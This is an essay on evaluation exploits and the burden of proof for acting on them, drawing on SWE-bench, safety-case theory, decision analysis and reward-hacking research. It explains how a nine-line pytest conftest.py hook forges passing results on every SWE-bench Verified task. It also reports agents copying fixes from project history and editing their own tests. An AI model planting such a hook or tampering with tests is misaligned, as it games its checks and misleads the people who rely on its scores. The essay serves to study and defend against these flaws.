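# When to act on an evaluation flaw that has been argued but not demonstrated

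## What an evaluation exploit is, and the difference between describing one and running one

An AI evaluation is a procedure that scores an AI system's behaviour. Companies rely on evaluations to decide whether a new model improves on the last one, and outsiders rely on them to track how fast AI is improving. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring procedure that anyone can run to compare systems. An evaluation exploit is a way to get a high score on an evaluation without doing its tasks.

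People who read a benchmark's code can often see how an exploit would work and write down the steps. Fewer run it, because that takes time and computing power and produces a tool for cheating. How much readers can conclude from the written steps alone depends on how the benchmark scores an AI system.

### From task to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. A grader is the logic that scores what the system did. It can be code, such as a software test or a text-matching rule, a second AI model, or sometimes a person. The harness is the software that runs the tasks, records each step, calls the grader and adds up the results. The announced score is usually the share of tasks that the grader marked as passed.

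The guide also separates what an agent writes from what it accomplishes. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. A flight-booking agent may end with a message confirming the booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checked only the message would give full marks to an agent that confirmed a booking it never made.

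SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, illustrates these parts. Each task is a real bug report from an open-source project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The agent reads the report and the project's code and returns a patch, a file that lists changes to the code. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 such tasks that software engineers checked. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* divides scoring into setup, patch application, test execution, grading and reporting. According to the source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the harness starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files, which holds the project as it stood before the fix. It applies the agent's patch there, runs a test script in the same container, and saves the script's output to a log. A grading function outside the container then searches the log for the result of each test. Each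 task lists the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing and the tests that passed before and should still pass. The task counts as resolved if all of these tests pass.

Laboratories use the same machinery to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that interviewed people in the business of building such tasks, gives unit tests and judging models as typical graders, and benchmarks use both. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature the company is retiring, documents one family of graders that return a grade between 0 and 1 and can be used for both evaluation and fine-tuning. In other set-ups, the score comes from a reward model, which developers train separately to score outputs. A defective grader makes a benchmark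 result wrong, but in training it changes the model itself, which comes to do more of whatever earned the undeserved score.

Reward hacking is when a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to training, where a model settles on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to benchmarks. This wider sense is more useful because the same grader can be used for both training and benchmarks. OpenAI suggests checking for reward hacking by having human experts score the same outputs. A model that has hacked its grader will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts.

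### Flaws, exploits and exploitation

A flaw is a property of an evaluation that could let a system's score rise without the system doing the task. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports a crude flaw in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Other flaws may never matter. Wang and colleagues point out that unnecessary internet access may give an agent no immediate way to cheat if nothing useful is online, but it can become serious when combined with a second flaw.

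Some gaps between score and reality involve no flaw of this kind. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that SWE-bench Verified uses an automated grader instead of review by a project's maintainers, so a model that scores 60% may not be able to resolve 60% of real bug reports. An agent can honestly try to fix a bug and still produce a fix that passes the grader but that the maintainers would reject.

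A described exploit is a step-by-step account of how to use a flaw, but nobody has yet carried out the steps. It becomes a working exploit, which security researchers call a proof of concept, once someone has run it and raised the score without doing the task. Observed exploitation means that an AI system has been recorded using the flaw on its own, in training or in testing. An auditor who sets out to cheat and succeeds learns what the grader will accept, but not whether any model would try the same thing.

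### Five levels of evidence, and one flaw taken through them

A report of a flaw can rest on any of five levels of evidence:

1. A bare claim. Someone asserts that the evaluation is exploitable and gives no mechanism.
2. An argument. The reporter names the faulty component, the steps of the exploit and the effect on the score.
3. A derivation or an offline simulation. Someone proves the effect from the scoring rule, or feeds invented inputs to the grader alone.
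4. A working exploit. Someone runs the whole thing on a copy of the evaluation, and the score goes up.
5. Observed exploitation. Someone finds an AI system using the flaw unprompted.

A described exploit is at the second or third level. Evidence does not always arrive in this order, and sometimes the first sign of a flaw is a model that has already exploited it.

The example throughout is a flaw in SWE-bench, whose grader accepts test results from inside a container that the submitted patch can alter. Suppose the maintainers, who can change the benchmark and its grader, receive a one-sentence message that a model can fake its test results. They can conclude hardly anything from it. Their only evidence is the sender's track record, and the sender might mean weak tests, leaked answers, or a grader that accepts forged output, each of which would need a different fix.

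An argument shows where to look for a flaw, and Wang and colleagues set this one out in full. Before the tests run, SWE-bench restores the test files that belong to the official fix but leaves other files from the submitted patch in place. Many Python projects run their tests with pytest, a program that automatically loads a configuration file named conftest.py from the top of the project. That file can register a hook, a piece of code that pytest runs at a set moment, which can overwrite each test's result before pytest prints it. The log that the grader reads then shows every test as passing.

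A maintainer can check most of this against the code. The patch and the tests share a container, and the score comes from the text of the log, which is enough to conclude that the design is unsound. It is less clear where the exploit would work. Django, a web framework that supplies some of the tasks, has its own test runner, and a pytest hook has no obvious way to affect it. The test script might also delete stray files at a point that the reader overlooked.

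The grading half of the argument is easy to settle without a container. Call F the set of tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and P the set that should go on passing. Let L(t) be the result that the grader finds in the log for test t. Then, leaving aside an allowance for skipped tests in P,

resolved ⇔ L(t) = passed for every t in F ∪ P.

The code shows that the patch affects this condition only through the log, so anyone who controls the log can determine the score. A doubter could instead simulate this by writing a false log by hand, with the usual start and end markers and a passing line for each test on the two lists, and giving it to the grading function, which the harness can run on a saved log. Both methods establish what the grader would do with forged results, but not whether a patch can forge them in the real container, where file resets and project settings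 might interfere.

Only running the exploit closes that gap. Wang and colleagues wrote the nine-line file and submitted the same patch for every task. The official harness marked all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks as resolved, although the patch fixed no bugs. This result removes the worries about Django and stray files, at least as far as the score goes.

A run is evidence only about the version that the auditors ran. By November 2026 the code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* contained a comment about the conftest.py trick and a check against it. The check rejects a result if the test command exits with an error status while the log shows no failure. This catches a patch that only prints false passing lines. But pytest determines its exit status from the results that the hook rewrites, so the original exploit would presumably produce a normal exit status and still succeed. That inference comes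 only from the code, and someone would have to run the exploit to be sure.

A larger doubt, about AI systems rather than graders, is whether any model would write the hook that an auditor wrote. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testing environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another, and they found that GPT-OSS, a different family, carried it over much more readily after supervised fine-tuning.

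To show that the SWE-bench flaw had been exploited, researchers would need a transcript in which an agent told only to fix a bug planted such a hook. Most cases they have reported from SWE-bench and similar tasks involve a related flaw, in which the agent has access to the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's version history. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found one agent that looked up on GitHub which files the official fix had changed and then reproduced the fix. NIST calls this solution contamination. These cases show that models will take shortcuts on this kind of task, which makes the hook a more credible threat, but blocking access to the answers would not stop an agent from planting one.

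The closest case comes from SWE-bench-Live, a related benchmark with more recent bugs. *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, by agnitripathi, describes an agent that edited the unit test deciding its own result so that the test matched its code. The author is building a tool to catch such tampering and so has an interest in finding it. The agent's fix was also correct, so the task would have deserved its pass anyway. Even a direct record of tampering can therefore leave it unclear how far the published score is wrong.

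### What it can mean to act on a report

Saying that a report of a flaw should count is ambiguous, because a maintainer or laboratory can respond to it in several different ways. The easiest is to record it, for instance in a public list of known issues. They can also attach a caveat to the scores. Epoch AI does this for a set of problematic tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It evaluates models on 484 of the 500 tasks and estimates the effect, which for GPT-5 Mini is the difference between 59.9% and 59.8%. A caveat with a number in it requires stronger evidence than a bare warning, since somebody has to work out how much the flaw changes the score.

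Fixing the grader can mean adding one check, like the exit-status test in SWE-bench, or changing the design. In the harness behind *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the agent runs as an unprivileged user who cannot read the reference patch, and the evaluator starts only after the agent has stopped. *DeepSWE v1.1* moved grading to a separate container so that an agent could no longer tamper with the test framework. That change alone would not fix SWE-bench, which already grades each patch in a fresh container, because the patch brings its own code into the environment that produces the results. Whoever approves a fix therefore needs to understand the mechanism in some detail and accept that scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

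A laboratory can also halt a run. This matters most in training, where each further step on a faulty grader may strengthen the wrong behaviour, but halting wastes expensive computing time. A stronger response is to withdraw the benchmark. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had given up the benchmark because of contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Wang and colleagues have since run a working exploit on all 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, so withdrawal can move users from one flawed grader to another.

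Finally, maintainers can credit the reporter, and ddkang invites readers to contribute exploits and fixes for existing benchmarks. Maintainers can also pay reporters, as software companies do through bounties, but then they have to decide what a reporter must show to be paid.

There is no reason to expect one level of evidence to suit all of these actions. A note in an issue list takes a few minutes to write and is easy to delete. Cancelling a training run or withdrawing a benchmark causes much larger losses, some of which fall on other people. The hard case is when a report names the component, the steps and the effect, perhaps with a derivation, but nobody has run the exploit or seen a model use it. Should the laboratory or the maintainer act then or wait for a demonstration? If they should act, does the description justify a note, a caveat, a fix, a halt, a withdrawal or a payment? And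 who has to produce the missing evidence, the person who described the flaw or the people who keep using the score?

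## Who should carry the burden of proof, and what each kind of mistake costs

A burden of proof is a rule about who must supply evidence on a disputed point, how much they must supply, and who loses if nobody supplies it. The last part determines what happens when a critic describes an exploit that nobody has run. If the critic carries the burden, the maintainer may leave the grader alone until somebody produces a working exploit. If the maintainer carries it, the affected scores don't count as valid until the maintainer shows that the exploit would fail.

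Either rule will sometimes give the wrong result. A maintainer may act on a flaw that does not exist (a false positive) and make a useless repair or discard good scores. Or the maintainer may dismiss a real flaw (a false negative), so that people keep choosing models by inflated scores or a laboratory keeps training a model to cheat. Much of the disagreement about the burden of proof is over which mistake to fear more.

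### The critic must demonstrate

In ordinary argument, whoever makes a claim has to support it. A described exploit is a claim about what a program would do, and the obvious way to support it is to run the program. In the SWE-bench example, a careful reader of the code could not tell whether Django's separate test runner or a file reset would block the forged results, but one run answered both questions. The critic has also already worked out the exploit, so they can often code it faster than anyone else.

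Putting the burden of proof on maintainers seems unfair, because nobody can check everything a model might try and so prove that a grader has no exploits. Lawyers call a demand for impossible evidence a devil's proof, and one remedy is to move the burden to the other side.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) argues that perturbation audits, which alter a benchmark's questions slightly and check whether the scores hold up, are themselves measurements and must be trustworthy before anyone uses them to judge a benchmark. The same applies to a report that a grader is broken, since the report can be prepared as carelessly as the grader was. This argument requires the critic's evidence to be good, but it doesn't require a working exploit. A proof from the grader's source code may be more reliable than a hasty run.

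A strict demand for demonstrations would also protect private evaluations from criticism, especially the graders that outsiders can least inspect. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) divides the duty to supply evidence according to who can see what. A developer can identify the exact version of the model, give access to the scoring rules and the result on each item, and report known failures. An outsider who has read only a description of a laboratory's training grader can do none of this and has no grader to test an exploit on.

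### The maintainer must answer

The case for the opposite rule starts with the maintainer's claim, which came first. Anyone who publishes a score invites people to draw a conclusion from it, and should give them reasons for that conclusion.

Educational testing has a developed theory of what those reasons look like. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument that leads from the score to a conclusion or a decision. Each step rests on assumptions, and validating the interpretation means finding evidence for them, especially the most doubtful. For SWE-bench the argument might run as follows:

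1. The log shows that the listed tests passed.
2. The tests did pass when they ran on the patched code.
3. Code that passes these tests no longer has the bug.
4. A model that fixes these bugs can fix similar bugs elsewhere.

The pytest hook casts doubt on the second step. The engineers who checked the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified supplied evidence for the third step, but that evidence cannot make up for a gap in an earlier step.

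Testing theorists also look for plausible rival hypotheses, which are other explanations of the same score. Kane credits earlier theorists with the insight that an interpretation's validity depends on the challenges people can raise against it. Here, "the patch forged the log" is a rival to "the model fixed the bugs". If the submitted patches are on file, the maintainer could easily check whether this rival is plausible for existing scores by searching for patches that add a conftest.py file. New submissions could still use the trick, because the search would not fix the grader.

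Kane thinks that someone defending an interpretation should make a positive case for it as well as answer critics. The challenges to any interpretation are potentially infinite, and someone who only responds to them may end up dealing with the loudest and most persistent. Writing a positive case also helps identify the serious objections, which are the ones that attack a step the interpretation needs.

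Safety engineers have a stricter rule for objections. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a drone or a medical device is safe enough to use, and a defeater is a reason to doubt some part of that argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes searching for defeaters systematically. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a doubted claim as unsupported until somebody investigates the doubt, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. The engineers can then refute the defeater. If it is correct, they must change the argument or the system or, if the problem is small enough, explicitly accept it as a residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to the most advanced AI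 models.

This gives critics a lot of power. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to hold up a case until someone looks into it. That may suit a small team of engineers who trust one another, but a public benchmark receives objections from anyone. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) ask more of the objector, partly to prevent frivolous challenges. Drawing on 46 papers, they list 16 things that engineers should document about a defeater and its handling, including the defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity, when it applies and which component it affects. They cite Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge with no defined scope. A described exploit that names the faulty component, the steps and the effect on the score already meets most of these requirements, while a bare claim meets none.

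Under the safety-case rule, a specific objection that nobody has answered leaves the score unsupported. The score may still be accurate, but nobody should cite it as though the objection had been resolved. The analogy is weaker for benchmarks because the owner of a safety case usually wants permission to operate something dangerous, so delay protects the public. Delaying the use of a benchmark may protect nobody if users switch to another one with a worse grader.

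### Raising an issue and winning it

The law offers a way to combine the two rules, because it splits the burden of proof. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* describes a burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence to raise an issue, and a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince whoever decides it. The standard for production is low, with some authorities asking for just a "scintilla of evidence" and others for enough that reasonable people could disagree. The standard for persuasion is much higher. A civil claim must be shown to be more probable than not, and a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

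One party can carry the burden of producing evidence on a question while the other carries the burden of persuasion. In a murder trial, the prosecution must prove that the accused intentionally killed someone, but it doesn't have to rule out every defence in advance. An accused who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence.

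This largely deals with the worry about the devil's proof. Under the same rule, a maintainer would have to answer a particular exploit only after a critic had described it well enough to raise the issue, and would not have to show that the grader has no exploits. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* offers a usable test of "well enough", which is whether there is a rational basis for a favourable result once the judge has drawn every reasonable inference in the party's favour. The maintainer could likewise assume, wherever that is reasonable, that the critic has read the code correctly, and ask whether the exploit would then raise the score. If it would, the report deserves an answer.

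It is harder to say who must then persuade, because civil law gives a different result. Prakken and Sartor take the case of a woman who says she was insane when she accepted a contract. She has to produce evidence of insanity and also persuade the court of it, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Criminal law gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, usually on the grounds that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. A contract dispute has no such imbalance. Which model benchmarks should follow therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

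Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no rule assigns. It falls on whoever would probably lose if no more evidence were offered, and it can move back and forth. Once a critic has described the pytest hook in detail, the burden is on the maintainer. If the maintainer points to a line in the test script that deletes the critic's file, the burden returns to the critic. Arguing this way can settle many reports without anyone running anything.

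### The standard depends on the stakes

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the consequences of being wrong should affect how much evidence a scientist requires. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they must. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

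One objection is that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. Similarly, a maintainer might announce a one-in-five chance that a flaw is real and let users decide what to do. Rudner replied that the scientist must still accept the hypothesis that the probability is one in five. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of his argument but defends a strengthened version of it for scientists who advise policy makers.

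Douglas's more practical reply, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is that scientists make risky choices long before they report a result, and that the people who use the result never see those choices. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven experts in 1990, had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Treating borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while treating them as cancer risks needless regulation. Maintainers face similar choices when they investigate a report. Someone who tries an exploit for an hour and then writes "could not reproduce" has accepted a high risk of a false negative that readers of the reply cannot see.

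*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It rejects any universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to match the evidence to the claim, how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), following Kane, argues that more abstract conclusions need stronger support. For example, a flaw that raises a score by two points may not matter if the claim is that a model beats its predecessor by thirty, but it may matter a lot if the claim is that the model is now as good as a professional programmer.

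If the standard of proof varies with the stakes, a maintainer can call the stakes low whenever a fix would be inconvenient. It helps to write down the consequences of each kind of mistake and compare them.

### A rule for fixing, testing or leaving alone

Suppose a maintainer has received a described exploit. Let p be the chance that the flaw is real and usable, L the loss if it is real and stays in place, and C the cost of the fix. Let D be the cost of a demonstration, and W the damage that a real flaw does while the test is going on. If the test always gives the right answer, the expected costs are:

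- fix now: C
- leave it: pL
- test first, then fix only if the flaw is real: D + p(C + W)

The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Only the cost of the fix varies, with p = 0.2, L = 100, D = 3 and W = 4 throughout.

| Cost of the fix (C) | Fix now | Leave it | Test first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as one extra check | 1 | 20 | 4 | Fix now |
| 5, such as a new grading container | 5 | 20 | 4.8 | Test first, barely |
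| 60, such as withdrawing the benchmark | 60 | 20 | 15.8 | Test first |

Given the same report and the same one-in-five chance that it is right, a maintainer should make the small fix at once but should not withdraw the benchmark without a test. Doing nothing never has the lowest expected loss in the table, even though the report is probably wrong.

The algebra shows what a demonstration is good for. Testing first is cheaper than fixing now when

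D + pW < (1 − p)C.

The left side is the cost of the test plus the expected damage during the delay. The right side is the cost of the fix multiplied by the chance that it is unnecessary, which is the most a test can be expected to save. So if the fix costs no more than the test, testing first is never cheaper, whatever the value of p.

The rule also puts numbers on the idea of a higher standard. If a fix costs 5, the maintainer should leave the report alone when p is below about 3%, test when it is between 3% and 22%, and apply the fix without testing when it is higher. If a withdrawal costs 60, the range for testing is about 8% to 89%. A written argument might well justify 30% confidence that an exploit works, but it would rarely justify 90%, so withdrawal will nearly always require a demonstration.

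W can be large in training, where a model may learn the wrong behaviour during the test. If W is 30 instead of 4, testing first has an expected loss of 10, compared with 5 for fixing the grader immediately, so the maintainer should fix it immediately. Often a smaller step, such as putting a warning beside the scores, can limit the damage while someone investigates. If a warning reduces W from 4 to 1, the expected loss from testing first is 4.2.

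The formula leaves out one benefit of a demonstration, which is that a working exploit lets the maintainer test the fix. The exit-status check that SWE-bench added probably doesn't stop the original pytest hook, and a maintainer who has the hook could find out by rerunning it. An easy fix that nobody has tested against an exploit may leave most of L in place.

### What a failed demonstration is worth

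A test can miss a real flaw, which the rule so far has not allowed for. An exploit may fail because the tester made a small error, ran out of time or overlooked a setting that someone else would have noticed.

Suppose that a tester who looks for an existing exploit finds it 60% of the time. Out of 100 reports with p = 0.2, 20 describe real flaws. The tester demonstrates 12 of these and misses 8, and the 80 mistaken reports fail too. So 8 of the 88 failures conceal a real flaw. By Bayes' rule, with s for the tester's rate of success,

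p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)] = 0.08 / 0.88 ≈ 0.09.

If the test fails to find an exploit, the chance of a real flaw drops from 20% to about 9%. Leaving the grader alone then has an expected cost of about 9, so a fix that costs 5 is still worth making. Since the maintainer should fix the grader whatever the test finds, the test is wasted. Testing and then fixing costs 8.8 in total, compared with 5 for fixing at once. In the middle row of the table, testing keeps its narrow advantage only if the tester finds about 99% of real exploits.

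The same 60% tester is still useful for deciding whether to withdraw the benchmark. If the tester finds no exploit, the maintainer can reasonably keep the benchmark, since the expected loss from keeping it is 9, much less than the 60 from withdrawing it. Testing first has an expected loss of about 18.7 once missed exploits are included, slightly less than the 20 for doing nothing.

A second failure by an independent tester would bring the chance down to about 4%, just low enough to skip the fix that costs 5. But a second tester who tries the same tricks as the first is not independent, so that failure adds little. Douglas describes a similar problem in the dioxin study. With only 50 rats at each dose, a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred would have looked harmless. The apparent safe level could have been just the limit of what the researchers could detect.

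A failed attempt is much stronger evidence when the tester knows why it failed. If the harness deletes every conftest.py file before the tests start, further attempts using those files are pointless, and the critic would need another way to reach the log. A maintainer who rejects a report after a failed test should therefore publish what the tester tried and where it failed. Gohar and colleagues want engineers to keep such records because a rejected objection can be as informative as a successful one.

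### Objections to the rule

The most natural objection is that p is a guess. Barrett and colleagues found such numbers hard to produce when they tried to quantify their confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and being 95% confident in the whole required being about 99.3% confident in each. With one set of example probabilities, two ways of combining them gave overall confidences of 0 and 0.2. The researchers also had language models play expert forecasters, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

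Applying the rule takes much less precision than that. A maintainer who can add a check at a cost of 1 only needs to know whether p is above 1%. When the best choice depends on the exact value of p, the options cost nearly the same, as with 5 and 4.8 in the table, so a wrong guess does little harm. Errors in L are more worrying, because L depends on how many people rely on the score, what they use it for and how often AI systems would exploit the flaw unprompted, and a maintainer may know none of this.

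A maintainer who makes these guesses may also have an interest in the answer, because he pays for the fix while users bear most of the loss. If he bears only a tenth of L, his expected loss from leaving the flaw is 2, less than the 5 he would spend on fixing it, so he will leave it, even though the expected loss to everyone together is 20. This is a good reason to make him answer specific reports in public, with his estimates and reasons, so that users can dispute them.

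Another objection is that anyone can now produce plausible reports in bulk, a problem that software projects already have, and even reading them takes time. Some scoring methods would make this worse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that gives the share of raised defeaters that have been resolved. A safety case with nine of ten resolved would fall to nine of thirty if someone raised twenty trivial ones. The rule is less vulnerable because weak reports have a low p. At p = 0.01, a fix that costs 5 and a test that costs 3 are both worse than leaving the report alone. For the remaining reports, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts that are most likely to be right and those that take the least effort to settle.

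Maintainers should estimate p for each component, though, as well as for each report. Ten different exploits might all depend on the grader's reliance on the same log. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%, and a single change to the grader would stop them all. If the ten reports only reword one idea, the chance is still 5%.

Frequent fixes also make scores hard to compare over time. Different graders may have scored a model tested in March and another tested in June, and rerunning every old model is expensive, or impossible if the developer has retired the model. This loss of comparability belongs in C, and for a popular benchmark it may be most of C. Maintainers can reduce it by collecting fixes into numbered versions. Suppose a change takes 1 unit of work and breaking comparability adds the equivalent of 4. A fix made alone then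 totals 5. In a batch of four, the fixes share the 4 units, so each totals 2. That is less than the demonstration would take, so the maintainer no longer has any reason to wait for one. Real flaws stay in place until the next version comes out, but a note beside the scores can warn users in the meantime. A laboratory training a model on the grader cannot rely on a note, because the model will keep learning from the faulty rewards.

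## Flaws established by reasoning alone: proofs, counterexamples and reading the grader

The decision rule in the previous section depends on p, the chance that a described flaw is real and usable. An argument alone can sometimes bring p close to 1. For example, someone who reads a short grader and sees that it never uses the answer hardly needs to run anything. But a valid proof can still give the maintainer nothing to repair.

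### A theorem that covers almost every reward

The reward in reinforcement learning is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is open to hacking. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average by the true standard, and J_proxy(π) the total it earns by the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

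J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise it is unhackable, and a higher proxy score never means a worse result.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy reward is [1, 0, 0]. This proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers its true return from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], is unhackable as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it dirty.

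That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 under [1, 1, 0] and a true return of 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, its proxy return rises to 0.6 and its true return falls to 0.6.

The main theorem generalises this. A proxy cannot be hacked if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other proxy can be hacked if the set of available policies contains an open set, which means roughly that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities a little in any direction. They assume a finite number of states and actions, policies that stay the same over time, and a reward for each step that does not depend on earlier history. They assume nothing else about how the environment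 behaves.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies, and moving in that direction raises the return. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some small move raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The robot's move was (+0.1, 0, −1), which changes the proxy return by +0.1 and the true return by −0.9. From any point in an open set, a small enough version of such a move stays inside the set.

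The theorem still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning all policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. For example, the robot that cannot act at random has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms.

If the theorem's assumptions roughly hold for a language model in training, a maintainer could conclude without reading the code that its grader is hackable. But the same conclusion would follow after any repair that left the grader imperfect. A fix is worth the effort only if it reduces the expected loss, and the theorem cannot show this because it applies equally before and after the fix. It also does not identify a faulty component or the size of the loss, and the two policies in the definition might differ by a trivial amount.

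Hackability also doesn't imply that training would ever reach the bad policy. The definition includes harmless cases. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable just because an agent that learns to wash dishes has passed up policies that score badly on dishes but solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built imperfect rewards and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

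The theorem justifies general precautions. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the policies an agent can reach or how hard it optimises, and checking any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. A laboratory can plan these precautions before anyone reports a flaw.

A less strict definition is more useful for judging a particular repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes it from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5. If it then maximises [1, 0, 0] and cleans only the first room,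 its true return falls to 1, so that proxy is hackable. Under [1, 1, 0] its true return rises to 2, so that proxy is not. Under this definition, a proof can separate a bad reward from an acceptable one, but only if someone can work out what the maximising policy would do.

### Counting the translations that BLEU cannot tell apart

BLEU scores a machine translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with human reference translations. The formula is public and fixed, so anyone can work out its consequences on paper. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) counted how many different sentences must receive the same score.

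Let p₁ be the share of the translation's words that appear in a reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. Their example is a flawed translation of a sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela, which begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. Of these, 15 match a reference, as do 10 of the 17 pairs, 5 of the 16 triples and 3 of the 15 four-word sequences. On its own the sentence would score about 0.42.

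The sentence can be cut wherever two neighbouring words form a pair that no reference contains. There are 17 − 10 = 7 such places, which leaves eight pieces. Every matching sequence of three or four words is made of matching pairs, so it lies inside one piece. Rearranging the pieces therefore keeps all the matches and the same length, so the score cannot fall. Eight pieces have 8! = 40,320 orders, and in general a sentence of k words with b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! versions that score as well. One of the 40,320 begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". A few sentences from one of the leading systems in a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ versions. The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so they could also be replaced with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the score.

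The argument proves, without anyone having to score 40,320 sentences, that BLEU gives equal scores to translations that readers would rate very differently. It doesn't prove that any translation system produces scrambled sentences, or that BLEU has ranked two real systems in the wrong order. Callison-Burch and colleagues called the argument a theoretical point and looked for failures in practice.

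In the 2005 evaluation, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations and editing the result. BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations kept when that entry was included, and 87% when it was excluded. This was a real failure, but BLEU had underrated a good translation, whereas the counting argument describes it rewarding a scrambled one. The evidence suggested using BLEU only to compare similar systems, rather than abandoning it.

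Researchers kept using BLEU. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) still described it as the standard metric seven years later, and noted that developers also trained systems to maximise it. Neural metrics such as COMET, which learn to predict human ratings, have since taken over much of its role, although many papers still report BLEU. These neural metrics track human judgement better, but nobody could repeat the counting argument on them because they have no short formula.

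### Rejecting a proposal because of a story

Some AI safety researchers reject a design on much less than a proof. *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced a contest that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of training a model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer and its trainers may not.

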